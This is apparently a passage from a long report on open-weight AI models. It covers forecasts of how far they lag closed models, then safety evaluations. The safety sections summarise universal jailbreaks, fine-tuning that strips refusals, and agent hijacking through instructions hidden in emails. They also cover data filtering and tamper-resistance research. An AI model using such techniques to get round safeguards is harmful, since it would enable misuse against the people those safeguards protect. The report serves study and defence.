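These calculations assume that the remaining developers carry on as before. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) observes that Chinese developers build on one another's published work, so those that remained would lose some useful ideas. They would also gain users, because only the most successful open models attract many, and so would have a stronger reason to publish.

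If two or three developers stopped releasing models, the lag would probably grow by a few weeks, or perhaps by two to four months if Moonshot were one of them. The larger risk is that new chip limits or Chinese export licences would stop most of these developers at once. The best new downloadable models would then come from American companies, and the lag would grow from Ergo's six months until one of those companies released something better.

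## The forecasts and how they turned out

Forecasts that some open-weight model would match GPT-4 came true well before their deadlines. Forecasts that compared open models with whatever model was best at the time have been much less accurate. Some people expected open models to take the lead and others expected them to fall far behind, but neither had happened by December 2026.

### A downloadable GPT-4

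In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B settled the Metaculus question about whether an open model would match the original GPT-4. The question had attracted 108 forecasters and still had five months to run. A similar Metaculus question, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, had a deadline two years later but had resolved "yes" by December 2024.

Metaculus shows a final forecast of 99 per cent for both questions. This doesn't show foresight, because people could change their forecasts until the questions resolved, and by then the answers were clear. A fair score needs a probability from before anyone knew the outcome.

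Metaculus's baseline score gives an indirect measure of the crowd's confidence. It averages 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) over the life of a question, where *p* is the probability the crowd gave to the correct answer. A constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0, and constant certainty in the correct answer scores 100. The crowd scored 22.0 on the question with the later deadline, about the same as a constant forecast of 58 per cent. Its average probability may have been higher, because an early resolution can also lower the score, but forecasters were probably far from sure for much of the time the question was open.

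On Manifold, where people bet play money, traders argued at length about what would count as matching GPT-4. The market *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024* used a single threshold, GPT-4's published score of 86.4 per cent on that test. A trader pointed out that a model with only 13 billion parameters had already exceeded that score after training on contaminated data. The market's creator also decided to count stolen weights as open source, because the market was about how far dangerous abilities might spread.

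Another market, Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4*, required a win rate within one percentage point of GPT-4's on the chat test AlpacaEval. The criteria didn't specify which GPT-4, and OpenAI had by then released several models under that name. One trader thought Nvidia's Nemotron had already passed if the target was the original GPT-4.

Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024* was the worst worded of these markets. It would resolve "yes" if an open model beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on "at least X" major benchmarks, but the creator never filled in the X. The model's codebase also had to be public. After Llama 3.1 405B came out, some traders expected a "yes", while others bet on "no" because Meta had published the weights but not everything else. The creator had stopped answering questions by then. Manifold lists the result as N/A, which cancels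 the bets.

Nathan Lambert's *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s* (Interconnects, 2024) expected open models to reach GPT-4's published scores that year. It called this only a first step, because a model can score well on tests and still be worse to talk to. Llama 3.1 405B reached those scores within months. The caveat also looks right, since open-weight models have often done better on public tests than on private ones.

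### A frontier model on New Year's Day

In *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters for separate predictions for 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The question resolved "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025.

Metaculus forecasters did very well on the 2024 question. Their baseline score was 91.8, the same as a constant forecast of 94 per cent for "no" would have earned. They did badly on the 2025 question. In December 2024 they gave a 15 per cent chance that an open model would be at the frontier on 1 January 2025. They gave 25 per cent for 2026 and 30 per cent for 2028.

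The Brier score measures how far off a probability was:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability of "yes", and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0 and completely wrong ones score 1. For the 15 per cent forecast, the result is

$$(0.15 - 1)^2 = 0.7225$$

An uninformed forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so this is a poor result. But the forecasters were mostly judging existing models, and their mistake may have been over what "frontier" meant. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models caught up in July 2024 and fell behind again in September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Cloutier and colleagues rate DeepSeek V3, released that December, almost level with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model. Anyone who took "frontier" to mean the best model available had good reason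 to say 15 per cent or less.

Metaculus had annulled the 2026 part of the question by early November 2025, so the state of AI on 1 January 2026 can't have been the reason. Metaculus annuls a question when it can't settle it fairly under the existing wording. Most likely, the test of "frontier" devised in October 2023 no longer worked two years later.

Other forecasters tried to avoid the word by naming a score gap. Manifold's *EOY 2025* asked whether the best open model would be within 50 Elo points of the best closed one on coding. At a gap of 50 points, the open model would lose about 57 per cent of direct comparisons. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA* set the limit at 7 percentage points on one science test. A trader objected that the gap would shrink below that limit anyway once every model scored close to 100 per cent. CAISI's comparison of June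 2026 supported the objection. GLM-5.2 was only 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond but 36 points behind on the private software test PortBench.

### LeCun's claim that open models would be "unbeatable"

On 14 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote, "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." Eliezer Yudkowsky then created a prediction market on Manifold, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'*, with a deadline at the end of 2025. It would resolve "yes" if open models were decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. Yudkowsky specified two ways to show this. Open models could fill the leaderboards while the successors of GPT-4 and Claude were far behind, or most business spending on running AI could go to systems built on open models. An unclear case would resolve "no".

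The Manifold market resolved "no" on 1 January 2026. An earlier copy of the page, from after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, shows a probability of 12 per cent, which gives the traders' forecast at that point a Brier score of 0.12², or 0.014.

They earned that score partly by reading the rules. Several traders complained that a cheap model that was nearly as good should count as "more cost-efficient". In early 2025 one argued that nothing beat DeepSeek's R1 for its price, and another later said the same of Kimi K2 Thinking, which cost about a quarter as much as the best closed models. A third replied that R1 was only sixth on a popular leaderboard. Yudkowsky's spending test made it hard for a cheap model to win, because a company that switches to one spends less.

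Even so, "no" was the right answer to LeCun's claim as written. A model that is slightly worse and much cheaper is a strong competitor, but rivals can still beat it. Open models didn't lead in spending either. Mozilla later found that they brought in 4 per cent of revenue.

A less dramatic forecast, made two months before LeCun's, has held up better. In *Open-source Language Models*, Huang (2023) drew on four case studies and interviews with people who had worked on open models. Huang predicted that open models would keep improving but that consistently matching closed ones would be hard, because the organisations most willing to publish had the least computing power. Meta was the great exception, and Huang expected progress to slow if Meta stopped publishing, because smaller developers could replace only part of what it supplied.

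Meta did stop publishing its best models, and open-weight models kept up without it. The general prediction was therefore correct, but Huang was seriously wrong about who would fulfil it. Huang's list of developers who might carry on included companies in France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, but none in China.

Forecasts about who "wins" can't be scored unless the forecaster defines winning. The criteria in Manifold's *Will open-source AI win* combined total output, real-world use and prestige. One trader argued that open models had already won because of the number of tokens they produced, and another objected that this covered only one of the three criteria. In March 2026 Manifold traders put the chance of a win by the end of 2028 at 32 per cent, but this figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as a win.

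### A steady delay of two years

In 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini published a set of questions about the future of AI, including one about open models. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* reproduces that question. Carlini wrote that an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken two years to match GPT-4, and that the delay had been "fairly consistent" since GPT-2.

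Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, not 24 months as Carlini wrote. The gap is about 23 months if counted from the day OpenAI finished training GPT-4, but the question's count starts at release.

GPT-2 fits the pattern less well. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and at first withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Huang recounts that two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models published a close copy six months later, in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing that Google had donated. GPT-3, from 2020, fits the pattern best, since in 2022 Meta released a model meant to equal it.

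The three delays were roughly 6, 24 and 16 months, so their average would have been a weak basis for a forecast. A forecaster who assumed a 24-month delay would have expected an open model to match GPT-4o in May 2026. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched it in December 2024, less than eight months after GPT-4o's release.

Manifold users have built markets on Carlini's question for several future years. The 2027 market puts the chance of a delay above 6 months at 50 per cent and above 12 months at 26 per cent. The expected value is 9.3 months, pulled up by small chances of very long delays. By the same kind of measure, taken on the day of release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in November 2026, so the expected value implies that the lag will grow more than fourfold. However, this forecast reflects the opinions of the only two people who had traded in the market.

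### A year behind, and the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes the scenario for mentioning open source only once, in passing. All the important events happen inside one or two leading companies and the governments that oversee them.

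The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who accepted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that open models were then "pretty good" but expected them to fall far behind within a couple of years. He reasoned that nearly all progress in methods came from the leading developers, who had stopped publishing.

Two years later, Aschenbrenner's forecast had mostly failed. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag were still only three and four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, gives him some support, since it found that the lag had grown since January 2025. But even the 8 to 10 months it found on private tests is not the large divergence he described. Secrecy held rivals back less than expected, partly because they could learn from a closed model's outputs without knowing how its developer had trained it.

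Kokotajlo replied in the essay's comments that a minor developer might release a model in 2028 as good as the best model of February 2027, but that much stronger systems would by then be in use throughout the economy and the military. A year is already a long time in AI, Kokotajlo wrote, and a model that far behind would be irrelevant during an "intelligence explosion".

The essay's author replied that the scenario treats the leading model of early 2028 as terrifying. With a one-year lag, anyone could download an equally capable model in early 2029, and the author saw no reason it would be harmless by then. When asked for evidence that a one-year lag would make open models irrelevant, Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's own research on how fast AI might improve.

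Kokotajlo and the essay's author disagree mainly about the speed of progress. At the frontier's recent pace, a model one year behind scores about 16 points lower on the ECI, slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If progress were five times as fast, a one-year lag would be about 80 points, and Kokotajlo's view would be easy to accept. At the present pace, the essay's author has the better case. The measured lag is also well short of a year, which strengthens the complaint that the scenario leaves out something important.

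Traders have nevertheless judged the longer lag more likely. *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI*, a Manifold market based on the scenario, stood at 75 per cent in spring 2026.

A commenter argued that the premise was false, since the lag hadn't exceeded eight months since mid-2023. The argument depends on three comparisons:

- Llama 2 (July 2023) with GPT-3.5 (November 2022), about 8 months
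- Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) with GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), about 8 months
- DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) with the first o1 models (September 2024), about 4.5 months.

Other measurements contradict the first comparison. Cloutier and colleagues found that Llama 2 was far behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and that open models didn't close the gap until July 2024. The lag was therefore over a year for part of 2023 and 2024. The commenter's claim about 2025 and 2026 is correct on most general tests.

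Another trader defended the price by counting models that companies use internally before releasing them. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months after training it, which would extend a four-month lag to eleven months. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of under four months for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which would make the lag about eight months. Even with these delays included, 75 per cent looks too high unless traders expect the lag to grow considerably by 2030.

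### The trend line that ended on 3 December 2026

In a June post, *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the extended line reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, meant the forecast partly as a joke and advised readers to cash in their pensions and fly to a remote island. The same post gives the average lag across 18 measures, mentioned earlier, which stayed flat at just under five months.

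On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis's fixed index. The trend line had underestimated the gap by three months. The flat average overestimated it by nearly two months, though on a different set of tests, and Epoch AI's estimate of four months was one month too long. Assuming no change would have been more accurate than following the trend.

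The line's forecast already looked doubtful in June. On the same index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind when it came out that month, and that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. The lag had fallen by about 0.36 months per month between those releases, but it would have had to fall by around 0.6 months per month from June on to reach zero by 3 December.

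The larger mistake was fitting a straight line to a lag that rises and falls in cycles. When a closed developer introduces a new technique, such as long reasoning, the lag grows because nobody else has it. The lag then shrinks as others work it out, until a closed developer introduces another. A line that starts near the top of one cycle and ends near the bottom of a later one will slope downwards even if the cycles never get smaller.

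The choice of start and end points therefore matters a great deal. The table shows the results of extending a straight line through different pairs of release-day lags from Raschka's figures for well-known open-weight models.

| First release | Second release | When the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (130 days) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (64 days) | 2028 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (71 days) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (64 days) | 2047 |
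| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (71 days) | Kimi K3, July 2026 (95 days) | never |

People are also more likely to draw such lines just after a new open-weight model comes out, when the lag has just dropped. Lambert observed in February 2026 that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off a round of discussion about how close open models have come. A chart that ends at one of these releases makes the trend look steeper than it is.

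Two other things should have raised doubts. First, much of the improvement on the headline index came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. It couldn't fall by another 13 months, so coding could add little further improvement. Second, the average lag across 18 measures stayed flat over the same period. If coding was just one of those measures, the lag on the other 17 must have grown by about 0.8 months on average.

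Copying also takes a minimum amount of time, because Epoch AI estimates that a new training run alone takes about three months. Faster copying can reduce the lag towards that minimum, but to eliminate it, open-weight developers would have to find the next technique themselves instead of depending on closed releases. A record of faster copying is poor evidence that they will.

### Forecasts still open

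Three forecasts for 2027 and beyond have serious support: that the lag keeps halving, that it stays about the same, and that it widens. It could widen because the difference in computing power grows or because AI systems speed up research inside companies with closed models. These causes would produce different evidence, so the table lists them separately.

| Forecast | What it predicts | What would count against it |
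|---|---|---|
| Continued halving | an open equal of the next era's first model within about 2.4 months | a wait of more than about 3.4 months |
| Constant lag | an open equal of Claude Fable 5.2 by about March 2027 | a whole year with an average lag below two months or above six |
| Widening through compute | a score gap that grows by about 2.7 ECI points whenever the compute disadvantage doubles | a doubled disadvantage and no larger score gap |
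| Widening through AI-assisted research | a growing score gap even if the compute disadvantage stays the same | faster progress at the frontier, matched by open-weight models |

The 2.4-month forecast assumes continued halving from the last era's 4.8 months, and 3.4 is the geometric mean of the two. It is hard to decide in advance what starts an era and which tests to use. Suppose Claude Fable 5 started one in June 2026. On Cloutier and colleagues' own composite, Kimi K3 passed it in 48 days, faster than halving predicts. On Artificial Analysis's fixed index, K3 was still below it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it only in November, after nearly five months, which would mean the lag had not shortened since the previous era. The halving forecast can't be proved wrong unless its supporters name the model and the tests beforehand.

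The forecast of a constant lag is the easiest to check, but only over a long period, because the lag grows by a day every day between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. If nobody publishes a stronger open-weight model by 3 March 2027, the lag on that index will pass six months. One wait of this length wouldn't refute the forecast, but two in a row would be strong evidence against it.

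The forecast that compute will widen the gap follows from the lag formula. If the leading closed developers' computing budgets grow fourfold a year and those of open-weight developers only twofold, the average ECI gap should rise from 8 points to nearly 11 within a year. That difference in growth might not hold if Chinese developers get enough chips at home or keep finding them abroad.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert reaches a similar conclusion by looking at funding instead of chips. Lambert describes the race on benchmarks as depending on how fast developers can copy and how long they can fund the work, and expected Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026. Moonshot, the leading one, had not run short, and it raised money in October. The clearer problems that autumn were limits on renting chips and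 better defences against distillation, which reportedly contributed to Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5.

Lambert also expects closed models to keep an advantage in qualities that benchmarks measure badly, such as handling unfamiliar problems. If so, open-weight models could stay only a few months behind on benchmarks and still lose customers who use an assistant for varied office work.

The score gap, rather than the lag in months, would show whether AI-assisted research was widening closed models' lead, because a faster frontier shortens the lag even when the score gap stays the same. Closed developers could double their pace and increase their lead in ability while the measured lag stayed the same or even shrank. Open-weight developers might speed up as much, since they can use their own models for research, and a model a few months behind the frontier may be nearly as helpful. If both sped up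 together, AI-assisted research would look much less important as a cause of a widening gap.

The forecast of a constant lag of three to six months has the best record so far and is the safest one for the first half of 2027. After that, the lag seems more likely to grow than to halve again. The new limits on chips and on distillation came into force in October and November 2026, too late to affect models already close to release.

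*Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, considers the most optimistic possibility. It gives a 35 to 45 per cent chance that an open-weight model will rank first on a major general leaderboard at some point in 2027, but only a 13 per cent chance that one will hold first place for at least a quarter of the year. The typical leader keeps its place for about seven weeks, so an open-weight model would need nearly two leads of normal length, and days spent in a tie count only half. When FutureSearch made the forecast in mid-2026, no open-weight model had ever held first place alone on such a leaderboard. If one led for three months in 2027, that would contradict the constant-lag forecast and both versions of the widening forecast.

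## What becomes of refusals once the weights are public

An open-weight model that matches a closed assistant on every test still has fewer protections. Its trained refusals are the only protection included in the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can alter those refusals.

### Which protections a download keeps

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer loses on the day it releases a model's weights. The account has some credibility because Z.ai, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, is describing the limits of its own safeguards.

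| Protection | In the weights? | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | yes | they work until someone retrains the model |
| Filters on requests and answers | no | each host decides whether to run one |
| Monitoring and account bans | no | the developer can't see who runs a private copy, or why |
| Marks that identify output as AI-made | mostly no | users can run the model without them |
| Fixes for newly found weaknesses | no | each user decides whether to install a new version |
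| Withdrawal of the model | no | nobody can recall the existing copies |

Closed services have weaknesses too. Testers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once. Z.ai can do the same on its own hosted service, but it can't repair copies running on other people's computers.

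A little further training can remove a model's refusals, because refusal training mostly changes whether the model uses its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain underneath.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that this sometimes happens with ordinary, harmless data, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less cautious without knowing it.

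The size of the best open-weight models gives some protection against misuse, since few people can run or retrain a model that needs dozens of processors. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They are probably right about who can modify such a model, but one group can share its modified copy for everyone else to use.

### Four kinds of release

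People often call any downloadable model that answers dangerous questions "uncensored", but such models have different histories.

| Model | Example | Why it does or doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA (2023) | nobody has taught it to act as an assistant, so it continues text of any kind |
| Assistant released with few refusals | GLM-5.2, on some hacking tasks | the developer's training didn't cover those requests, or allowed them |
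| Assistant whose refusals someone else removed | WizardLM-Uncensored (2023) | a third party made a version without them |
| Assistant released with strong refusals | gpt-oss (2025) | the developer trained it to decline dangerous requests |

In May 2023, the software developer Eric Hartford published WizardLM-Uncensored, a version of the assistant WizardLM without its refusals. Similar models have been common among open-weight releases ever since.

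Differences in how strongly models refuse at release matter for assigning responsibility and for ordinary users, most of whom use a model without modifying it. They matter much less against a determined attacker, who can turn a model like gpt-oss into the equivalent of WizardLM-Uncensored. Strong refusals at release therefore reduce casual misuse but can't be the main defence against a capable group.

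### Why the first open assistants neglected harmlessness

Nathan Lambert's 2023 Interconnects post *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* tries to explain why open projects had put so little work into refusals. It borrows two terms from Anthropic, helpfulness (how well a model does what the user wants) and harmlessness. Every popular leaderboard measured only helpfulness. A developer who worked on harmlessness would gain nothing in the rankings and might drop a few places, because training a model to be harmless tends to make it slightly worse at other things.

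Another obstacle was the cost of "red-teaming", in which companies paid people to try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Lambert guessed that each candidate model needed 1,000 to 10,000 such answers checked. Large companies paid mainly to protect their reputations. The typical user of an open model was a small company building a prototype, and Lambert could not say who would pay on its behalf.

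The third reason was the order of training. In Anthropic's published recipe, developers first trained a helpful model and then used it to train a harmless one. Lambert counted five steps and placed open developers at the first, because they had working instruction-following models but not yet a good reward model or a successful reinforcement learning run.

Many open developers had trained their models on ChatGPT's replies, which included stock phrases about what a language model should not comment on. Some left replies containing such phrases out of the training data and called the resulting models "uncensored". Lambert noted that the Wizard models did better on automatic tests of helpfulness than the versions they were based on. Developers often published these models with a warning that they could produce harmful output, and Lambert expected people to build products on them regardless.

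This account explains 2023 well but much less of 2026. The recipe is now public, and even a project as small as Olmo 3 includes safety training. A well-funded developer that releases an assistant with few refusals today has probably chosen to, or has given the work a low priority. The incentive from leaderboards remains because the general indices still don't count refusals.

### Two evaluations of GLM-5.2

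In mid-2026 two organisations tested how often GLM-5.2 declines dangerous requests. CAISI ran the model with no added filter, as a private user might. It used three sets of tasks:

- **Malicious cyber requests.** The 30 requests covered such things as writing attack software and sabotage, and each stated a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI posed them plainly and then again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model.
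- **Exploit development.** On ten tasks from ExploitBench, CAISI counted how many messages a model completed, out of a possible 300, before it began to refuse or a filter stopped it.
- **Sensitive biology questions.** CAISI measured how often a model complied fully and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so not every compliant answer should count as a success for the attacker. It never refused any of the ten exploit tasks. It answered the biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

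The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks involving "dual-use" knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7, which SaferAI tested for comparison, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

Differences in task wording probably explain most of the apparent disagreement between the two evaluations about cyber requests. CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose. Its exploit tasks did not, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them, just as it refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. The model seems to react more to stated intentions than to the work itself. Attackers can leave out their intentions, so such refusals mainly stop careless ones. A model that refused all exploit work would be safer but would also turn away people testing their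 own software, and the Opus result suggests that Anthropic was willing to turn away a good many of them.

Neither comparison shows that GLM-5.2's weights contain weaker refusals than Claude's. CAISI tested the American models, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as the public gets them, with the companies' external filters switched on. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between downloading a model and using a service, but it doesn't separate the models' own refusals from the filters, which may have stopped many of the requests that Claude appeared to refuse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without filters, so comparing those three is a better test of the refusals in the weights.

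CAISI also warns that its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because it used only prompts and did not remove the model's trained refusals.

Resistance to agent hijacking, also covered in the same report, is likely to last longer than refusals. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent that reads it will act for the attacker. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it resisted automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. The person who runs the model has no reason to remove this resistance, because it protects them, but may have a reason to remove refusals, which restrict them.

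### Z.ai's next release

Z.ai appears not to have replied publicly to either evaluation. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings, The Next Web reports. But in August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

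The journalists Baptista and Chen list the protections that Z.ai added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only if the host runs them, so only the training is certain to reach everyone who downloads the model.

That training did not hold up well in Anthropic's tests. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such cyber capabilities, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a tracker by the security company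 Gray Swan also found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training models from scratch on data that excluded certain parts of biology.

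The researchers listed suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents and set aside every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter dropped all of the documents set aside, about 8 per cent of the total. A milder version had a small language model review some of them and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

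The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no loss.

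They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtering remained effective throughout. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering had clear limits, however:

- **Supplied information.** When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it perfectly well. A model with web search could therefore recover some of what it lacks. The researchers note that a person could run the same search, which limits the extra help such a model gives.
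- **False information.** Training on invented biology, in the hope of making the real facts harder to learn, brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores.
- **Behaviour.** Other studies have filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

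The last point suggests that filtering training data will help less against hacking than against biological weapons. Writing an exploit draws on ordinary programming skill, which models learn from a huge number of documents and which every developer wants them to keep.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can do that could train for longer. They put more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The harmless WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. That argument is plausible for individuals but much weaker for a state. The models were also small and only modestly capable (the unfiltered one scored about 50 per cent on the original test), so the experiment doesn't show how a frontier model would behave.

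Several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed or how well that worked. Developers of biological models have been more specific. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi, and that ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

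### Filtering in 2026

Two later projects tried to improve on the method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, which is encouraging for its use at the frontier. They concede that dual-use material is hard to classify, but consider filtering safer than relying on current post-training protections.

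In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second step. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To see how well this lasted, they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. RMU is an existing method that scrambles a finished model's knowledge of a subject.

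| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made relearning take 20 times as much text as filtering alone, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion on which the model trained. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

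These figures seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of retraining, while filtering alone failed after 100,000 in DETER. This is most likely because the two studies define recovery differently. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi test when a model can predict the text of medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model learns quickly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues test whether it can answer specific questions. The suppressed models in DETER also still lagged on medical exam questions well after they had caught up at predicting text. A claim that a safeguard "survives" a given amount of retraining therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

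### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Filtering requires training a new model from scratch. Hardening an existing one would be much cheaper, and researchers have tried several methods. Circuit breaking trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal calculations. Latent adversarial training disturbs those calculations to provoke bad answers and trains the model to behave well anyway. TAR simulates an attacker's retraining and trains the model to resist it.

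These methods work quite well as long as nobody modifies the weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked as well as filtering against ordinary prompts and did better on some multiple-choice questions. It also stopped a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do.

Retraining the model mostly removes the protection. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers trained on Wikipedia text with no harmful content. They left TAR out of their comparison because earlier studies had found that it struggled against retraining, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

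Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall results because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with the relevant texts.

Later results have been broadly similar. In DETER, adding RMU to filtering increased resistance by only about half at the largest model size, with no sign of improvement as models grew. The August 2026 review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as unsolved.

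### Testing the worst case before release

A developer who can't prevent tampering can still find out what it would achieve, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals, so they trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested those.

OpenAI compared the results with its "High" level, at which its policy calls for strong safeguards before release. According to the gpt-oss model card, the altered model did not reach that level in either field, even though OpenAI had used its own advanced training tools. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

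This test is better evidence about an open-weight release than any count of refusals, because it measures what the model can still do once its refusals are removed. It helps a developer decide whether to publish but doesn't itself protect anyone. If the result is bad, the developer can only filter the data and retrain, or keep the weights private. The result also goes out of date quickly, because OpenAI could test only the methods available in 2025, while attackers can apply later methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

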